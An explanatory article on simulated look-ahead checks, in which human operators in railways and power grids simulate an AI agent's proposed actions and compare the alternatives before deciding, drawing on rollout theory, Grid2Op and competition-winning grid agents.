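# Testing an AI agent's proposals in simulation before a human operator acts

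## What a simulated look-ahead check is

A simulated look-ahead check lets a person examine an automated recommendation before acting on it. A computer program proposes an action for a running system, such as switching a power line or holding a train. The person in charge simulates that action and the alternatives in a model of the system, compares the predicted results, and then decides what to do.

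The check is part of a wider arrangement in which software may gather information and suggest decisions, but a human carries out every action. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), which studies power grids, railways and air traffic, calls this "AI-assisted full human control". The paper also notes that grid engineers already explore their options by running simulations manually, guided by experience. A look-ahead check applies this practice to a machine's proposals.

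### The loop, step by step

The agent is the program that proposes actions. Many agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high reward; others are built on a language model. An agent's policy is the function it uses to choose an action given the state of the system. The operator is the person who decides whether an action goes ahead, such as a train dispatcher or a patient with an insulin pump. The simulator is a model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action.

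A check starts from the system's present state, such as the positions of trains, the current in each power line, or a patient's glucose reading. Sensors supply this data, and any error in it carries into every simulated run. The agent then proposes one or more actions, and the operator may add others. The options should include doing nothing, because without it the operator cannot tell whether a proposal improves on leaving the system alone.

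For each candidate action, the simulator produces one or more roll-outs. A roll-out is a single simulated run that starts from the present state, takes the candidate as its first action, and then follows a stated policy until it reaches the horizon, a fixed number of steps or minutes. The run needs a policy because more decisions follow the first one. In train dispatching, for example, the simulator has to assume how trains will be dispatched after the first action.

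An operator with a minute to decide cannot read thousands of simulated states, so the software summarizes each roll-out in a few key performance indicators (KPIs), such as the highest loading on any line or the total delay. The operator compares the KPIs across the candidates, then accepts the proposal, picks an alternative or rejects them all. If the forecast seems unreliable, the operator can also order a stress test, which repeats the roll-outs under worse conditions than expected.

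The last step is to compare the real outcome with the prediction after the operator acts. One mismatch may be bad luck, but a persistent one suggests simulator error, the difference between what the simulator predicts and what the real system does. Engineers can look for this error by replay, which means re-running a recorded period of real operation in the simulator. Replaying the period unchanged shows whether the simulator reproduces what happened, and changing one decision gives an estimate of what would have happened instead. Live operation tests only the prediction for the action the operator chose, so the predictions for the rejected candidates go unchecked.

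### Scoring a candidate

When the designers can express what they want as a reward at each step, a candidate's results collapse into one number. Let $s$ be the present state and $a$ the candidate. Run $n$ roll-outs to horizon $H$, each starting with $a$ and then following a fixed policy $\mu$, and write $r_t^{(i)}$ for the reward at step $t$ of roll-out $i$. The score is the average total:

$$\hat{Q}_H(s,a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t^{(i)}$$

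A quantity that the operator wants to keep low, such as delay, enters with a minus sign.

How large $n$ must be depends on how much chance the system contains. Tesauro and Galperin (1996), in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, the best-known early work on the method, point out that a system without randomness needs only one roll-out per candidate. They studied backgammon, where dice strongly affect the outcome. A typical position offers about 20 legal moves, and the good ones often differ in value by around 0.01 points a game, so telling them apart takes 10,000 or more simulated games per move. The number is so high because random error in an average shrinks with the square root of $n$, which means that halving it takes four times as many runs. Tesauro and Galperin avoided most of this work by dropping moves that had fallen clearly behind or were practically tied with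 the leader.

An average can also hide rare disasters. Two candidates may have the same average score even though one of them ends in disaster once in every hundred runs. An operator would want to know which one, and this is one reason to show a worst case next to the average.

### An invented example: holding a train

Suppose a local train is due to leave a junction at 10:00. An express carrying passengers who are transferring to it is late and will arrive at 10:05. The agent proposes holding the local until 10:06, and the dispatcher compares this with releasing it on time.

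Beyond the junction the line becomes single track, where trains in opposite directions can pass only at certain stations. A second local, coming the other way, is due to leave one of these stations at 10:26, once the first local has cleared the track. In the rest of each roll-out, the policy is that trains meet at the stations set in the timetable. The simulator has no randomness, so each candidate needs only one run. The dispatcher's office counts a missed connection between two trains as 10 minutes of delay. The express is late either way, so the totals exclude its delay.

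| Horizon | Candidate | Total delay | Missed connections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | Hold | 6 min | 0 | −6 |
| 20 minutes | Release | 0 min | 1 | −10 |
| 60 minutes | Hold | 17 min | 2 | −37 |
| 60 minutes | Release | 0 min | 1 | −10 |

Over 20 minutes, holding the train looks better, because it adds six minutes of delay but saves a connection, which the exchange rate counts as 10 minutes. Over an hour, the held train reaches the passing station late and delays the second local by six minutes as well. A third train, stuck behind the second, loses five. The second local then reaches the junction too late for two onward connections. Releasing the train is now better on both KPIs, so the exchange rate no longer affects the choice.

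The longer horizon is not necessarily the better choice for the dispatcher, because more can happen in an hour that the simulator did not foresee. The 60-minute result also assumes that nobody will step in later, so the score in the table applies only to "hold, then stick to the timetable", not to every plan that begins with holding. If the dispatcher would later move the meeting of the two locals to a station nearer the junction, the second train might lose no time, and holding could be the better option.

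Designers of real dispatching tools also have to choose a horizon. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes an assistant that the German rail infrastructure company is piloting in six areas, the busiest with 2,200 train journeys a day. The assistant has 60 seconds to find the plan with the least total delay at passenger stops, taking train priorities into account. Zieger and Richta report that a plan for the next 20 minutes is often enough, because so much can change after that, but that single-track lines with widely spaced crossing stations sometimes need a longer one. The assistant resembles a look-ahead check but isn't strictly one, because it computes a single recommended plan by mathematical optimisation instead of simulating several for the dispatcher to compare. The dispatcher still decides whether to accept the recommendation and,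 for now, telephones accepted ones to the signal setter.

### Why choosing by roll-out should help

There is a classic mathematical reason to expect good results from this procedure. For any policy $\mu$, called the base policy, $V_\mu(s)$ is the expected total reward from state $s$ if $\mu$ makes every decision to the end. $Q_\mu(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from $s$ if action $a$ comes first and $\mu$ makes every decision after it. The roll-out score estimates $Q_\mu(s,a)$ when the simulator is exact, the runs go to the end and there are enough of them.

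Choosing the action with the highest $Q_\mu$ and then following the base policy $\mu$ does at least as well, on average, as following $\mu$ from the start. The action $\mu$ would choose is one of the candidates, and its value is exactly $V_\mu(s)$, because taking it and then following $\mu$ is the same as following $\mu$ from the start. The highest $Q_\mu$ among the candidates is therefore at least $V_\mu(s)$.

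The result survives if the operator repeats the check at every step. Call the resulting policy $\mu'$. Bertsekas (2019), in *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the proof by working backwards from the end. At the final stage there is nothing left to decide, so the two policies are equal. Suppose that from the next step onwards $\mu'$ does at least as well as $\mu$ from every state. Then

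$$V_{\mu'}(s)\;\ge\;Q_\mu(s,\mu'(s))\;\ge\;Q_\mu(s,\mu(s))\;=\;V_\mu(s)$$

The first inequality holds because $\mu'$ takes its chosen action and then does at least as well as $\mu$ would. The second holds because $\mu'$ chose the action with the highest $Q_\mu$. This is called policy improvement, and the older method of policy iteration applies it repeatedly.

Backgammon players used "rollout" to mean playing a position out many times with different dice. In *Learning and Improving Backgammon Strategy*, Galperin (1994) let a program choose its moves this way, and it beat the version without rollouts 75% of the time. Two years later, he and Tesauro tried the method on several players. One of these, a simple neural network that played at a weak intermediate level, lost to the strong program TD-Gammon by 0.52 points a game without rollouts and by 0.01 with them. According to Bertsekas (2024)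 in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, he, Tsitsiklis and Wu extended the idea in 1997 to general optimisation problems without randomness and established the main improvement results for them. Work on problems with randomness followed.

Backgammon was an easy place to start because the rules are fixed and the odds of the dice are known exactly, so the simulator could be accurate about almost everything except the opponent. The base player made the moves for both sides in the simulated games, but the real opponent was a different program. The theorem therefore did not strictly cover the matches against that program, and the large gains in them are an experimental finding. The size of the gains surprised Tesauro and Galperin, because the theory guarantees an improvement but does not predict how large it will be.

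The theorem's conditions are harder to meet outside board games. The first is an exact model. *Nonmyopic Global Optimisation via Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2024) treats perfect knowledge of the system's dynamics as essential to the guarantee. With an imperfect simulator, how much of the benefit remains depends on the size of the simulator's errors. Scores based on too few runs may also rank the candidates wrongly.

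Running every roll-out to the end is often too slow, and a power grid's operation has no end. One remedy is to stop early and add an estimate of how good the state reached is. Tesauro and Galperin did this with a neural network, stopping after 7 or 11 steps, and still cut the average loss per move by a factor of 3.5 to 6.6. (They distrusted the top figure because the network under test had also produced the answers used for grading.) But the guarantee of improvement may not hold with such an estimate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that improvement follows when the look-ahead uses the true value of some actual policy, but is not assured when it uses an arbitrary estimate of value.

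Li and Bertsekas (2024), in *Most Likely Sequence Generation for n-Grams, Transformers, HMMs, and Markov Chains*, likewise note that roll-outs with an early cut-off can do worse than the base policy, though they regard the known cases as artificial and apparently rare. In their tests on 50 randomly generated problems of 100 steps each, cutting the roll-outs to 10 steps made little difference. That is encouraging, but real networks have many single-track lines, and a randomly generated problem need not have one just past the cut-off.

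The theorem assumes that whoever chooses always takes the option with the highest score, but a human operator may not. A dispatcher who looks at several KPIs and chooses the option with the second-best total, because it strands fewer people late at night, may be making the better decision, but the theorem doesn't cover that choice. It also doesn't guarantee the result on any particular evening, since "at least as well" refers to an average over chance.

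### Training, testing and internal search

A look-ahead check assesses whether a proposed action is a good idea in the system's current state. Simulators have other uses that are easy to mistake for this check, such as training. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual training procedure, in which the agent practises in a simulator while a human watches, then moves to the real environment once the human judges it ready. That judgement is about the agent in general, so each new proposal still needs a look-ahead check, however well the agent did in training.

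Researchers can also test an agent before deployment to judge its general performance. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) describes a digital twin of British airspace. A digital twin is a simulator fitted to one real system and updated with its data. Researchers can give an agent control of one sector on a recorded day, while traffic in the other sectors replays as it flew, and measure how safely and efficiently the agent worked. A good result is a reason to let the agent make proposals at all, but it is weaker evidence about a proposal made on a day unlike any in the test set.

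Internal search is the method most similar to a look-ahead check, because the computation can be identical. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, looks many moves ahead before each turn, and Bertsekas stresses that it plays far better this way than its trained network would alone. Tesauro and Galperin's backgammon program also searched internally, running the roll-outs and playing the highest-scoring move without showing anyone the alternatives. *From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) observes that language-model agents likewise explore many branches while the user sees only the one path they propose, and argues for showing people the simulated futures before they commit. An agent that has searched well may deserve more trust, but its operator still has only a recommendation to go on. The search becomes a look-ahead check only when the operator can see the rejected branches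 with their predicted results and compare them before choosing.

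## Power grids: trying a switching action on the simulator first

The simulations that grid engineers already run by hand use the load-flow calculation, which computes the current in every line from the power entering and leaving the grid at each point. Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2022) argue in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* that the same fast simulators make it possible to train agents for grid operation, since reinforcement learning needs a great many trial runs.

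### Overloaded lines and the ways to relieve them

Current heats a power line, so every line has a thermal limit. Operators watch the loading ratio:

$$\rho_b=\frac{\text{current in line } b}{\text{thermal limit of line } b}$$

A line at 0.9 has a tenth of its capacity left, and a line above 1 is overloaded. If the overload lasts, protection equipment disconnects the line. Its current then moves to the remaining lines and may overload them too, so a single fault can grow into a blackout.

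An operator cannot send current down a chosen line, because current divides among all the available paths according to their electrical properties. One way to relieve a bottleneck is to change what enters the grid. In redispatch, the operator has a power plant on one side of the bottleneck produce less and a plant on the other side produce more. In curtailment, wind or solar plants cut their output. Both cost money. *Transmission Topology Optimization Using Accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) puts the cost of managing congestion in Germany at €3.3 billion in 2023 and €2.9 billion in 2024.

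The other remedy is to change the grid's connections, which engineers call its topology. Inside a substation, lines, generators and consumers connect to metal bars called busbars, which are normally joined by a switch called a coupler. If the operator opens the coupler and moves some of the lines to the second bar, the substation becomes two separate points in the network and the current redistributes. Switching involves no payments to power plants, but Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) note in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* that it wears the equipment and carries a small risk of failure or human error.

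Finding a switching action that works is the hard part. On a test grid with 118 substations and 186 lines, Dorfer and colleagues count 72,958 possible single actions and, in theory, $2^{532}$ configurations. Human operators choose from the options they know from experience. An agent may propose an action outside those options, which is useful, but the operator then has no experience to judge it by.

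Whatever the operator does must also respect the N-1 rule: the grid has to survive the loss of any one element. Suppose two identical lines run side by side, each loaded to 0.6. Nothing is overloaded, but if one line fails, the other has to carry 1.2. Planners therefore look at the worst loading over all lines $b$ and all single failures $c$. For topology $g$ at time $t$ this is

$$L(g,t)=\max_{c}\,\max_{b}\,\rho_b^{(c)}(g,t)$$

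and the rule requires it to stay at or below 1.

### Grid2Op and its forecasts

Most research on agents for this problem uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE, the company that runs the French transmission grid. RTE also uses it for its Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, in which agents operate a simulated grid for days or weeks. Time usually advances in five-minute steps, and a blackout ends the run. At each step, the agent receives the state of the grid, including the loading ratio of every line, and may act.

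RTE's developers wanted agents to have forecasts, as real operators do, so they provided a function, `simulate`, that tries an action without changing the running grid. According to Grid2Op's *Observation* page, the function applies the action to the current grid, adds the forecast demand and generation for the next step, and solves the load flow. It returns the predicted state, the reward and a flag that indicates a blackout.

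The prediction can be wrong even when the forecast is perfect. Grid2Op can use one load-flow solver for `simulate` and another for the "real" grid, an option the developers provide to mimic the fact that no solver captures everything. Limits on how fast generators can change their output also cause an error. Suppose a generator can rise by at most 5 MW in a step, its schedule already raises it by 2 MW, and the agent asks for 5 MW more. The running grid allows only 3 MW of the request. A user who simulates the same request on the state already reached gets the full 5 MW, because that calculation has no previous step from which to measure the rise.

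There are two ways to look more than one step ahead. A call to `simulate` with `time_step=3` combines the action with the forecast for three steps from now and solves the load flow once, skipping the steps in between. Chained calls simulate one step at a time, each starting from the state predicted by the previous call. The difference matters for overloads because Grid2Op, by default, disconnects a line after two steps above its limit. A single calculation for the third step cannot show that the line would already have been disconnected.

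The forecast environment makes it more convenient to step through time. It is a complete copy of the simulated grid, loaded with the forecasts, and follows the same rules as the original. A user can simulate whole plans in it or run a tree search. It runs only as far ahead as the forecasts go, unless the user supplies others. According to the documentation, bad forecasts will produce useless results.

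If an environment lacks forecasts several steps ahead, Grid2Op's *Time Series Handlers* can add them. One handler gives the agent the exact future demand and generation, which the developers describe in the code as unrealistic. Another adds noise to those exact values. Readers of a published result should check which kind of forecast the agent had, because forecast error is one of the main reasons a look-ahead check goes wrong, and exact forecasts remove it.

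### Ranking the candidates

Grid2Op's *Model Based / Planning methods* page sets out several ways to use these functions. The simplest is to take k candidates, such as the k actions that a neural network rates highest, simulate each one and keep the best. Another is to keep the action after which the grid stays up longest. Both rules can share one roll-out procedure, in which a plan is a list of one or more actions:

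```
roll_out(plan, H):
    state ← present state
    peaks ← empty list
    for t = 1 to H:
        action ← plan[t] if the plan goes that far, otherwise "do nothing"
        state, blackout ← simulate(state, action)
        if blackout: append ∞ to peaks and return peaks
        append the highest line loading in state to peaks
    return peaks

lowest_peak(plans, H):
    return the plan whose roll_out has the smallest maximum

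longest_safe(plans, H):
    for each plan, count the steps before the first peak above 1
    return the plan with the highest count
```

The documentation's version of the second rule counts steps until a blackout. The version above counts only until the first overload, which is stricter and closer to what an operator wants to know.

In this invented example, a line is about to overload, and the agent proposes two switching actions, A and B. The operator simulates A, B and doing nothing for three five-minute steps, with no further action after the first step. The table shows the highest loading on any line, assuming every line stays in service.

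| Candidate | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Highest | Steps before an overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 2 |
| B | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 3 |
| Do nothing | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0 |

With a horizon of one step, A is clearly better. With three steps, B is better on both KPIs. With two steps, A has the lower average loading (0.925 against 0.945) but B has the lower peak (0.95 against 0.97), so the choice depends on the KPI. An operator who saw only one of these numbers would not know how close the choice was.

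If the same line stays overloaded throughout the do-nothing row, Grid2Op's default protection disconnects it after two steps, so a faithful roll-out might show another line in trouble at step 3 instead of a loading of 1.12. Even so, the row shows that the operator needs to act.

As with the held train, the score applies only to doing A and then nothing else. A plan such as "A, then move a second line ten minutes later" has to be simulated separately. In Grid2Op's samples, the agent carries out only the first action of the best-scoring plan, then plans again from the new state. The operator can do the same, which limits the damage if the forecast for the later steps is wrong.

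### Stress tests

B peaks at 0.96, which leaves little room for error in the forecast. A stress test measures how much. Grid2Op provides a separate tool for this, described on Grid2Op's *Simulator* page, which lets the user replace the forecast with any demand and generation:

```
demand_margin(action, demand, generation):
    margin ← "fails without stress"
    for extra = 0%, 1%, 2%, ..., 10%:
        result ← predict(action, demand × (1 + extra),
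                                 generation × (1 + extra))
        if result has no solution or any loading is above 1:
            return margin
        margin ← extra
    return margin
```

Generation must rise with demand because the two must balance, apart from losses. If loadings scale in proportion to demand, a 4% increase takes B's step-3 loading to 0.96 × 1.04 = 0.998, so B passes, but a 5% increase takes it to 1.008, so B fails. A fails at step 3 even with no increase in demand.

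The timing of the stress matters as much as its size. At step 1, demand could rise by more than 13% under A before any line overloaded, but only by about 6% under B. An operator who stress-tested only the next five minutes would therefore have had seemingly stronger grounds for choosing A than the plain simulation gave. The sample code scales up present demand, so to test the third step, the user has to enter the forecast for that step and scale it instead.

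Raising demand everywhere by the same percentage is also only one way for a forecast to be wrong. Wind may drop in one region and pick up in another, which changes the direction of the flows and not merely their size. Grid2Op's documentation suggests raising demand in one area, adding renewable output or disconnecting lines. The last of these gives a direct test of the N-1 rule:

```
dangerous_losses(action):
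    after ← predict(action)
    dangerous ← empty list
    for each line still in service:
        result ← predict(disconnect that line, starting from after)
        if result has no solution or any loading is above 1:
            append the line to dangerous
    return dangerous
```

One of Grid2Op's samples disconnects five chosen lines in turn and ranks actions by how many of these losses the grid survives. That is a reasonable ranking, but the N-1 rule allows no failures, and an operator is better served by a list of the lines whose loss causes one than by a count. Testing every line also takes much more computation, since 25 candidate actions on a grid with 186 lines need about 4,650 load-flow calculations for a single moment. It makes sense to drop the candidates with no chance of passing first.

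The stress tool does not model the passage of time, so it ignores the waiting time between two actions on the same equipment, never runs batteries down, and keeps overloaded lines connected. It is therefore useful for checking how close a state is to its limits, but not for predicting what happens next. For example, it reports a predicted loading of 1.3 without simulating the cascade that might follow.

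### The agent that won in 2022

The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions produced several agents that combined learning with some form of search. Dorfer and colleagues describe some that preceded their own. One paired search with a neural network trained by evolution, a method that needed a lot of data. Another, from a team led by Deunsol Yoon, predicted a desirable topology and then planned the sequence of switching actions to reach it. A later competition also scored agents on the alarms they raised.

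Dorfer and colleagues at the Viennese company enliteAI won the 2022 edition with an agent based on AlphaZero. While the grid is safe, the agent only moves it back step by step towards the standard topology. It takes other actions when a line approaches its limit, with the threshold set at 98% loading. To keep the problem manageable, the team first ran a brute-force search and kept only the 2,000 switching actions that most often came out best.

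During training, the agent chooses actions by Monte Carlo tree search. The present state is the root of the tree, each branch is a switching action, and each node is the state that the simulator predicts. The search repeatedly walks down from the root. At each node $s$, AlphaZero takes the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the average value found so far below that branch, and $P$ is the probability that the neural network gives the action. $N(s)$ and $N(s,a)$ count earlier visits to the node and the branch, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is large for actions with a high $P$ and few earlier visits, so the search tries them before concentrating on actions with a high $Q$. When the walk reaches a state not yet in the tree, the program adds it, estimates its value and updates the averages on the way back up. The search results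 then serve as training data for the network.

The team adapted AlphaZero to the grid by replacing its learned estimate of value with a simple rule that assumes the present reward will continue. That assumption fits a grid that changes slowly, but the resulting estimate is not the value of any actual policy, so the improvement theorem for roll-outs does not cover it. They also stopped each search as soon as it had found enough states from which the grid could run safely for a while. The agent then takes the action that leads to the longest run in the tree, much like the `longest_safe` rule above. These changes let the team train on 64 processor cores and one graphics processor, whereas DeepMind used thousands of specialised chips for chess and Go.

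The trained network handles only switching. A separate optimiser proposes redispatch, and simulation decides between them:

1. If only one of the two proposals brings every line below 98% in the simulation, the agent takes that one.
2. If both succeed, it takes the switching action, which avoids the cost of redispatch.
3. If neither does, it takes the network's five best switching actions, works out a suitable redispatch for each, simulates the five combinations and picks the one with the least remaining congestion.

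In the combined actions, the network's top-ranked switching action was the best one to combine with redispatch in only 65% of cases. In the other 35%, an operator who saw only the top recommendation would have missed the better combination.

The team tested the agent on 52 weeks of data not used in its training, running each week with ten random seeds. An "opponent" in the simulation disconnected lines at random times. The results below are from these tests, not the competition.

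| Method | Steps survived | Redispatch and curtailment per step | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 19.2% | 0 MW | 9 ms |
| Redispatch and curtailment only | 74.5% | 989 MW | 31 ms |
| Switching: network's first choice, unsimulated | 50.4% | 0 MW | 13 ms |
| Switching: best of the network's top 25 in simulation | 65.3% | 0 MW | 34 ms |
| Switching: best of all 2,000 in simulation | 61.1% | 0 MW | 153 ms |
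| Switching: tree search with the true future | 76.9% | 0 MW | 1,714 ms |
| Top 5 switching actions with redispatch | 82.1% | 396 MW | 53 ms |

The most informative comparison for a look-ahead check is between the same network with and without simulation. Simulating the network's 25 top-ranked actions and choosing the best raised survival from 50.4% to 65.3%, so the gain comes from the simulation. This took about 20 milliseconds a step. A program made the final choice in these tests, so they don't show whether a human looking at the same 25 results would choose as well.

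The brute-force method simulated all 2,000 actions and took the one with the least immediate congestion, yet it survived for less time than the method that simulated only 25. Dorfer and colleagues conclude that switching actions have long-term effects on one another. The brute-force method has the same weakness as the operator who picks A in the example above, because it always chooses the action that looks best for the next step. The network had learned from deeper searches, so its shortlist left out many of the actions that look good only briefly.

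The tree search in the table had access to the true future, so its 76.9% is an upper bound for switching alone on this grid and can't be compared fairly with the other results. The strongest method used no tree search while running. Compared with using redispatch and curtailment alone, it cut their use by 60% and kept the grid running longer. Its 82.1% would be disastrous on a real grid, but the test was much harsher than normal operation.

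Meppelink (2023), in *A Hybrid Reinforcement Learning and Tree Search Approach for Network Topology Control*, reversed the arrangement. He first trained a neural network to imitate actions that had done well in simulation, then used a tree search to check the network's suggestions before the agent acted. The search again did better than brute force, and he likewise found that switching without redispatch limited the method.

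### Planning tomorrow's switching

Operators have only minutes to deal with an unexpected overload, but they resolve most congestion in a plan made the day before. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023), Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues adapted the 2022 agent to day-ahead planning. They added a setting, $\alpha$, from 0 (redispatch only) to 1 (switching only). An operator can produce several plans for the same day with different settings and compare their remaining congestion, number of switching operations and amount of redispatch.

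The team tried five settings on 246 days with congestion. Congestion is expressed as a percentage of what remains if nobody acts, switching as a percentage of the amount in the switching-only plan, and redispatch as a percentage of the amount in the redispatch-only plan.

| $\alpha$ | Remaining congestion | Switching operations | Redispatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.48% | 2.8% | 95.7% |
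| 0.5 | 0.39% | 56.6% | 20.4% |
| 0.75 | 0.37% | 84.6% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 5.20% | 100% | 0% |

Every mixed plan left less congestion than either pure one. However, the plans don't change in proportion to the setting. They become completely different between 0.25 and 0.5, and the amount of switching at 0.25 is far from a quarter. This is a good reason to compare the simulated plans and not just the settings. Fuxjäger and colleagues expect smaller savings on a real grid, partly because operators may avoid switching actions that bring only a slight benefit.

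They then stress-tested switching-only plans in the way described above. They made each plan with the original forecast and evaluated it on four altered versions: all wind output 10% lower, all 10% higher, and two in which wind rose by 25% in one half of the grid and fell by 25% in the other. More than three quarters of the actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing. A small share made congestion much worse, with overloads that the team calls potentially disastrous.

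Switching is therefore fairly robust overall, but the operator most needs to recognise the few fragile actions, which a good average doesn't identify. Stress-testing each plan individually would reveal them. Fuxjäger and colleagues were considering such a test for their real-time assistant, which finds a ranked list of actions in under three seconds and leaves the operator to simulate them and confirm one.

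### Newer agents, exact methods and evolutionary search

Results from 2026 are hard to rank because the studies differ in their grids and goals. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, wanted to make a learned agent readable. They trained a neural network on a small Grid2Op grid with 14 substations, recorded its choices whenever a line was loaded above 85%, and fitted a decision tree with 100 end points to those choices. In 100 test runs of up to three weeks, the tree completed 59, the network 37, and a policy of doing nothing 3.

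The tree probably beat its teacher network because that network had not finished learning and still chose partly at random. Most of the time the tree picks one of two switching actions, and an engineer can follow the tests that lead to each. The engineer would still need a simulation to see what the action does to the grid. In one run that the tree completed, it briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit, which a look-ahead check might have caught. Dmitruka and Freivalds call for contingency checks before any real use. The test grid also had only 14 substations, so the results are weak evidence of how the tree would perform on a national grid.

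Groeneveld and colleagues find every best trade-off for a whole day without using learning. Their data come from TenneT, the Dutch grid company, and cover one heavily congested day when the worst N-1 loading of the standard topology peaked at 144%. A plan specifies a topology for each of the 24 hours. They compare plans on four quantities: the worst N-1 loading, the largest number of extra busbar splits at any time, the number of topology changes, and the hours spent away from the standard topology. They keep a plan if no other plan is at least as good on all four and better on at least one.

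With at least 19,590 topologies available in every hour, there are more than $10^{100}$ possible plans. Operators want few changes, so the method skips most of these plans. A plan with five changes has six blocks of hours, and there are only $\binom{23}{5}=33{,}649$ ways to cut the day into six blocks. For each block, the program looks up the topology whose worst hour in that block is least bad. Once the load flows are ready, the search takes under three minutes.

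It found 83 distinct trade-offs. One plan cut the worst loading to about 80% with five changes, and others brought it below 100% with only one. The team also ran an evolutionary search, which randomly alters and recombines plans and keeps the better ones. After half an hour, its best configuration had found 9 of the 83 trade-offs, and no configuration had found a plan that brought the worst loading below 100%. An operator who saw only the evolutionary results would reasonably have concluded that switching could not solve the problem that day. A look-ahead check has a similar limitation, because it compares only the candidates it receives and can't show whether a better one exists.

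The comparison covered one day on one grid and included neither a learned agent nor GridOptions, TenneT's existing planning tool. Groeneveld and colleagues regard learned agents as promising for fast decisions during operation, but note that these agents generally cannot provide the complete set of best trade-offs. Their own method cannot handle some goals, such as minimising the number of individual busbar operations needed to get from one topology to the next, and for these they still recommend evolutionary search.

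Westerbeck and colleagues run an evolutionary search much faster by using a graphics processor. Their program evaluated 768,064 topologies for one European grid in three minutes. It sorts them into 552 cells by how many lines they disconnect, how many substations they split and how many connections they move, and keeps the best in each cell. This gives the operator a range of options from cautious to drastic. Planners at two European grid companies are evaluating the program, which has to finish within 15 minutes to leave them time to review its proposals.

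On the first grid, the best topologies cut the total N-1 overload from 1,269 MW to 160 MW. The simplest solutions needed two splits, or one split and two disconnections. No single split or disconnection helped, so a best-of-k check on single actions would have rejected every part of the solution. On the second grid, two splits and two disconnections cut the overload from 2,637 MW to 905 MW. Two disconnections alone cut it to 918 MW. Westerbeck and colleagues think operators would probably choose the simpler option, since the difference barely exceeds a typical forecast error.

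The program is fast because it uses a simplified load-flow model, the DC approximation, which ignores voltage problems and losses. A slower and more accurate AC calculation then checks the most promising candidates. On the second grid, only 16.9% of them passed. About a quarter failed because the AC calculation showed no improvement, or more overloaded lines, where the simplified model had predicted a benefit. Many others failed because the AC calculation reached no solution, which can indicate collapsing voltage but can also result from faulty data or a poor starting guess.

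The Dutch plans use the same DC approximation and have not been checked with an AC calculation, so "below 100%" means only that the simplified model predicts no overload. The 16.9% comes from a single moment on a different grid, so it is a poor guide to how many of the Dutch plans would pass an AC check. It is still reason enough to run the AC calculation on any plan before an operator acts on it. Even then, Westerbeck and colleagues leave short circuits and dynamic stability for the operators to study separately.

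## Control-room assistants: what operators are shown and how they respond

Grid operators tested switching actions in simulators long before any program proposed them. Their routine already includes a look-ahead check, so an assistant's value depends on what it adds to that routine.

### Testing remedies by hand

In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) describe this routine at RTE, where they work. Operators can test switching, redispatch, the use of batteries, or a cut of a few percent in consumption. Forecasts cover the next few hours in five-minute steps, but operators enter much of the data by hand. The tools evaluate only one moment at a time, so operators have to work out for themselves how an action at nine o'clock will affect their options at eleven.

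Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, observed eight operators in a TenneT control room over two half-shifts and spoke with four of them. The operators tested their hypotheses about the state of the grid by running a "study", a calculation of how a particular configuration would behave. They also checked the weather and electricity prices, because an overload sometimes disappears by itself when the weather changes or a low price leads producers to cut back.

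The forecasts run only every one to three hours, so they soon go out of date. During Koster's visit, congestion appeared that no forecast had predicted. The senior operator isolated part of the grid, which relieved the overload but left the grid less secure, and then searched several systems for the cause. Under such pressure, operators sometimes watch only the bar charts of line loading. Koster concludes that the timing of information matters as much as its quality. If an assistant offers ten alternatives at such a moment, the operator may not read them. Two half-shifts of observation are too few to show how often such moments occur.

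How long an operator can keep comparing options depends on the remedy. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, use the term "last time to decide" for the latest moment at which an action can begin and still take effect before the deadline:

$$t_{\text{last}}=t_{\text{deadline}}-t_{\text{lead}}$$

Suppose a line will overload at 15:00. A power plant that needs two hours to start must receive its order by 13:00, while a switching action that takes ten minutes can wait until 14:50. Waiting gives the operator a better forecast but rules out the slower remedies. An operator comparing proposed actions therefore needs to know the latest time to start each one, as well as its effect.

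### RTE's proposed assistant

Marot and colleagues at RTE argue that adding more screens to control rooms no longer works, because operators have to piece together information from dozens of displays and alarms themselves. They propose "hypervision", a single interface organised by task. Each task describes a problem, such as an expected overload, with its priority and the time left to solve it. It also lists the available actions with their expected effects, and later records the operator's decision. Operators can share tasks with colleagues.

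The operator could reorder the tasks or tell the assistant that a line is under maintenance, and the assistant could ask for clarification. When a prediction is uncertain, the assistant should give the probable cause, such as missing data or a volatile wind forecast, so the operator can judge whether to wait for a better forecast.

The assistant would also warn operators of undesirable consequences before an action and report afterwards how the grid developed. According to Marot and colleagues, operators get little of this feedback today and would gain experience much faster with it. The researchers do not prescribe a fixed set of KPIs, because the useful ones depend on the task, and they want operators to help choose them.

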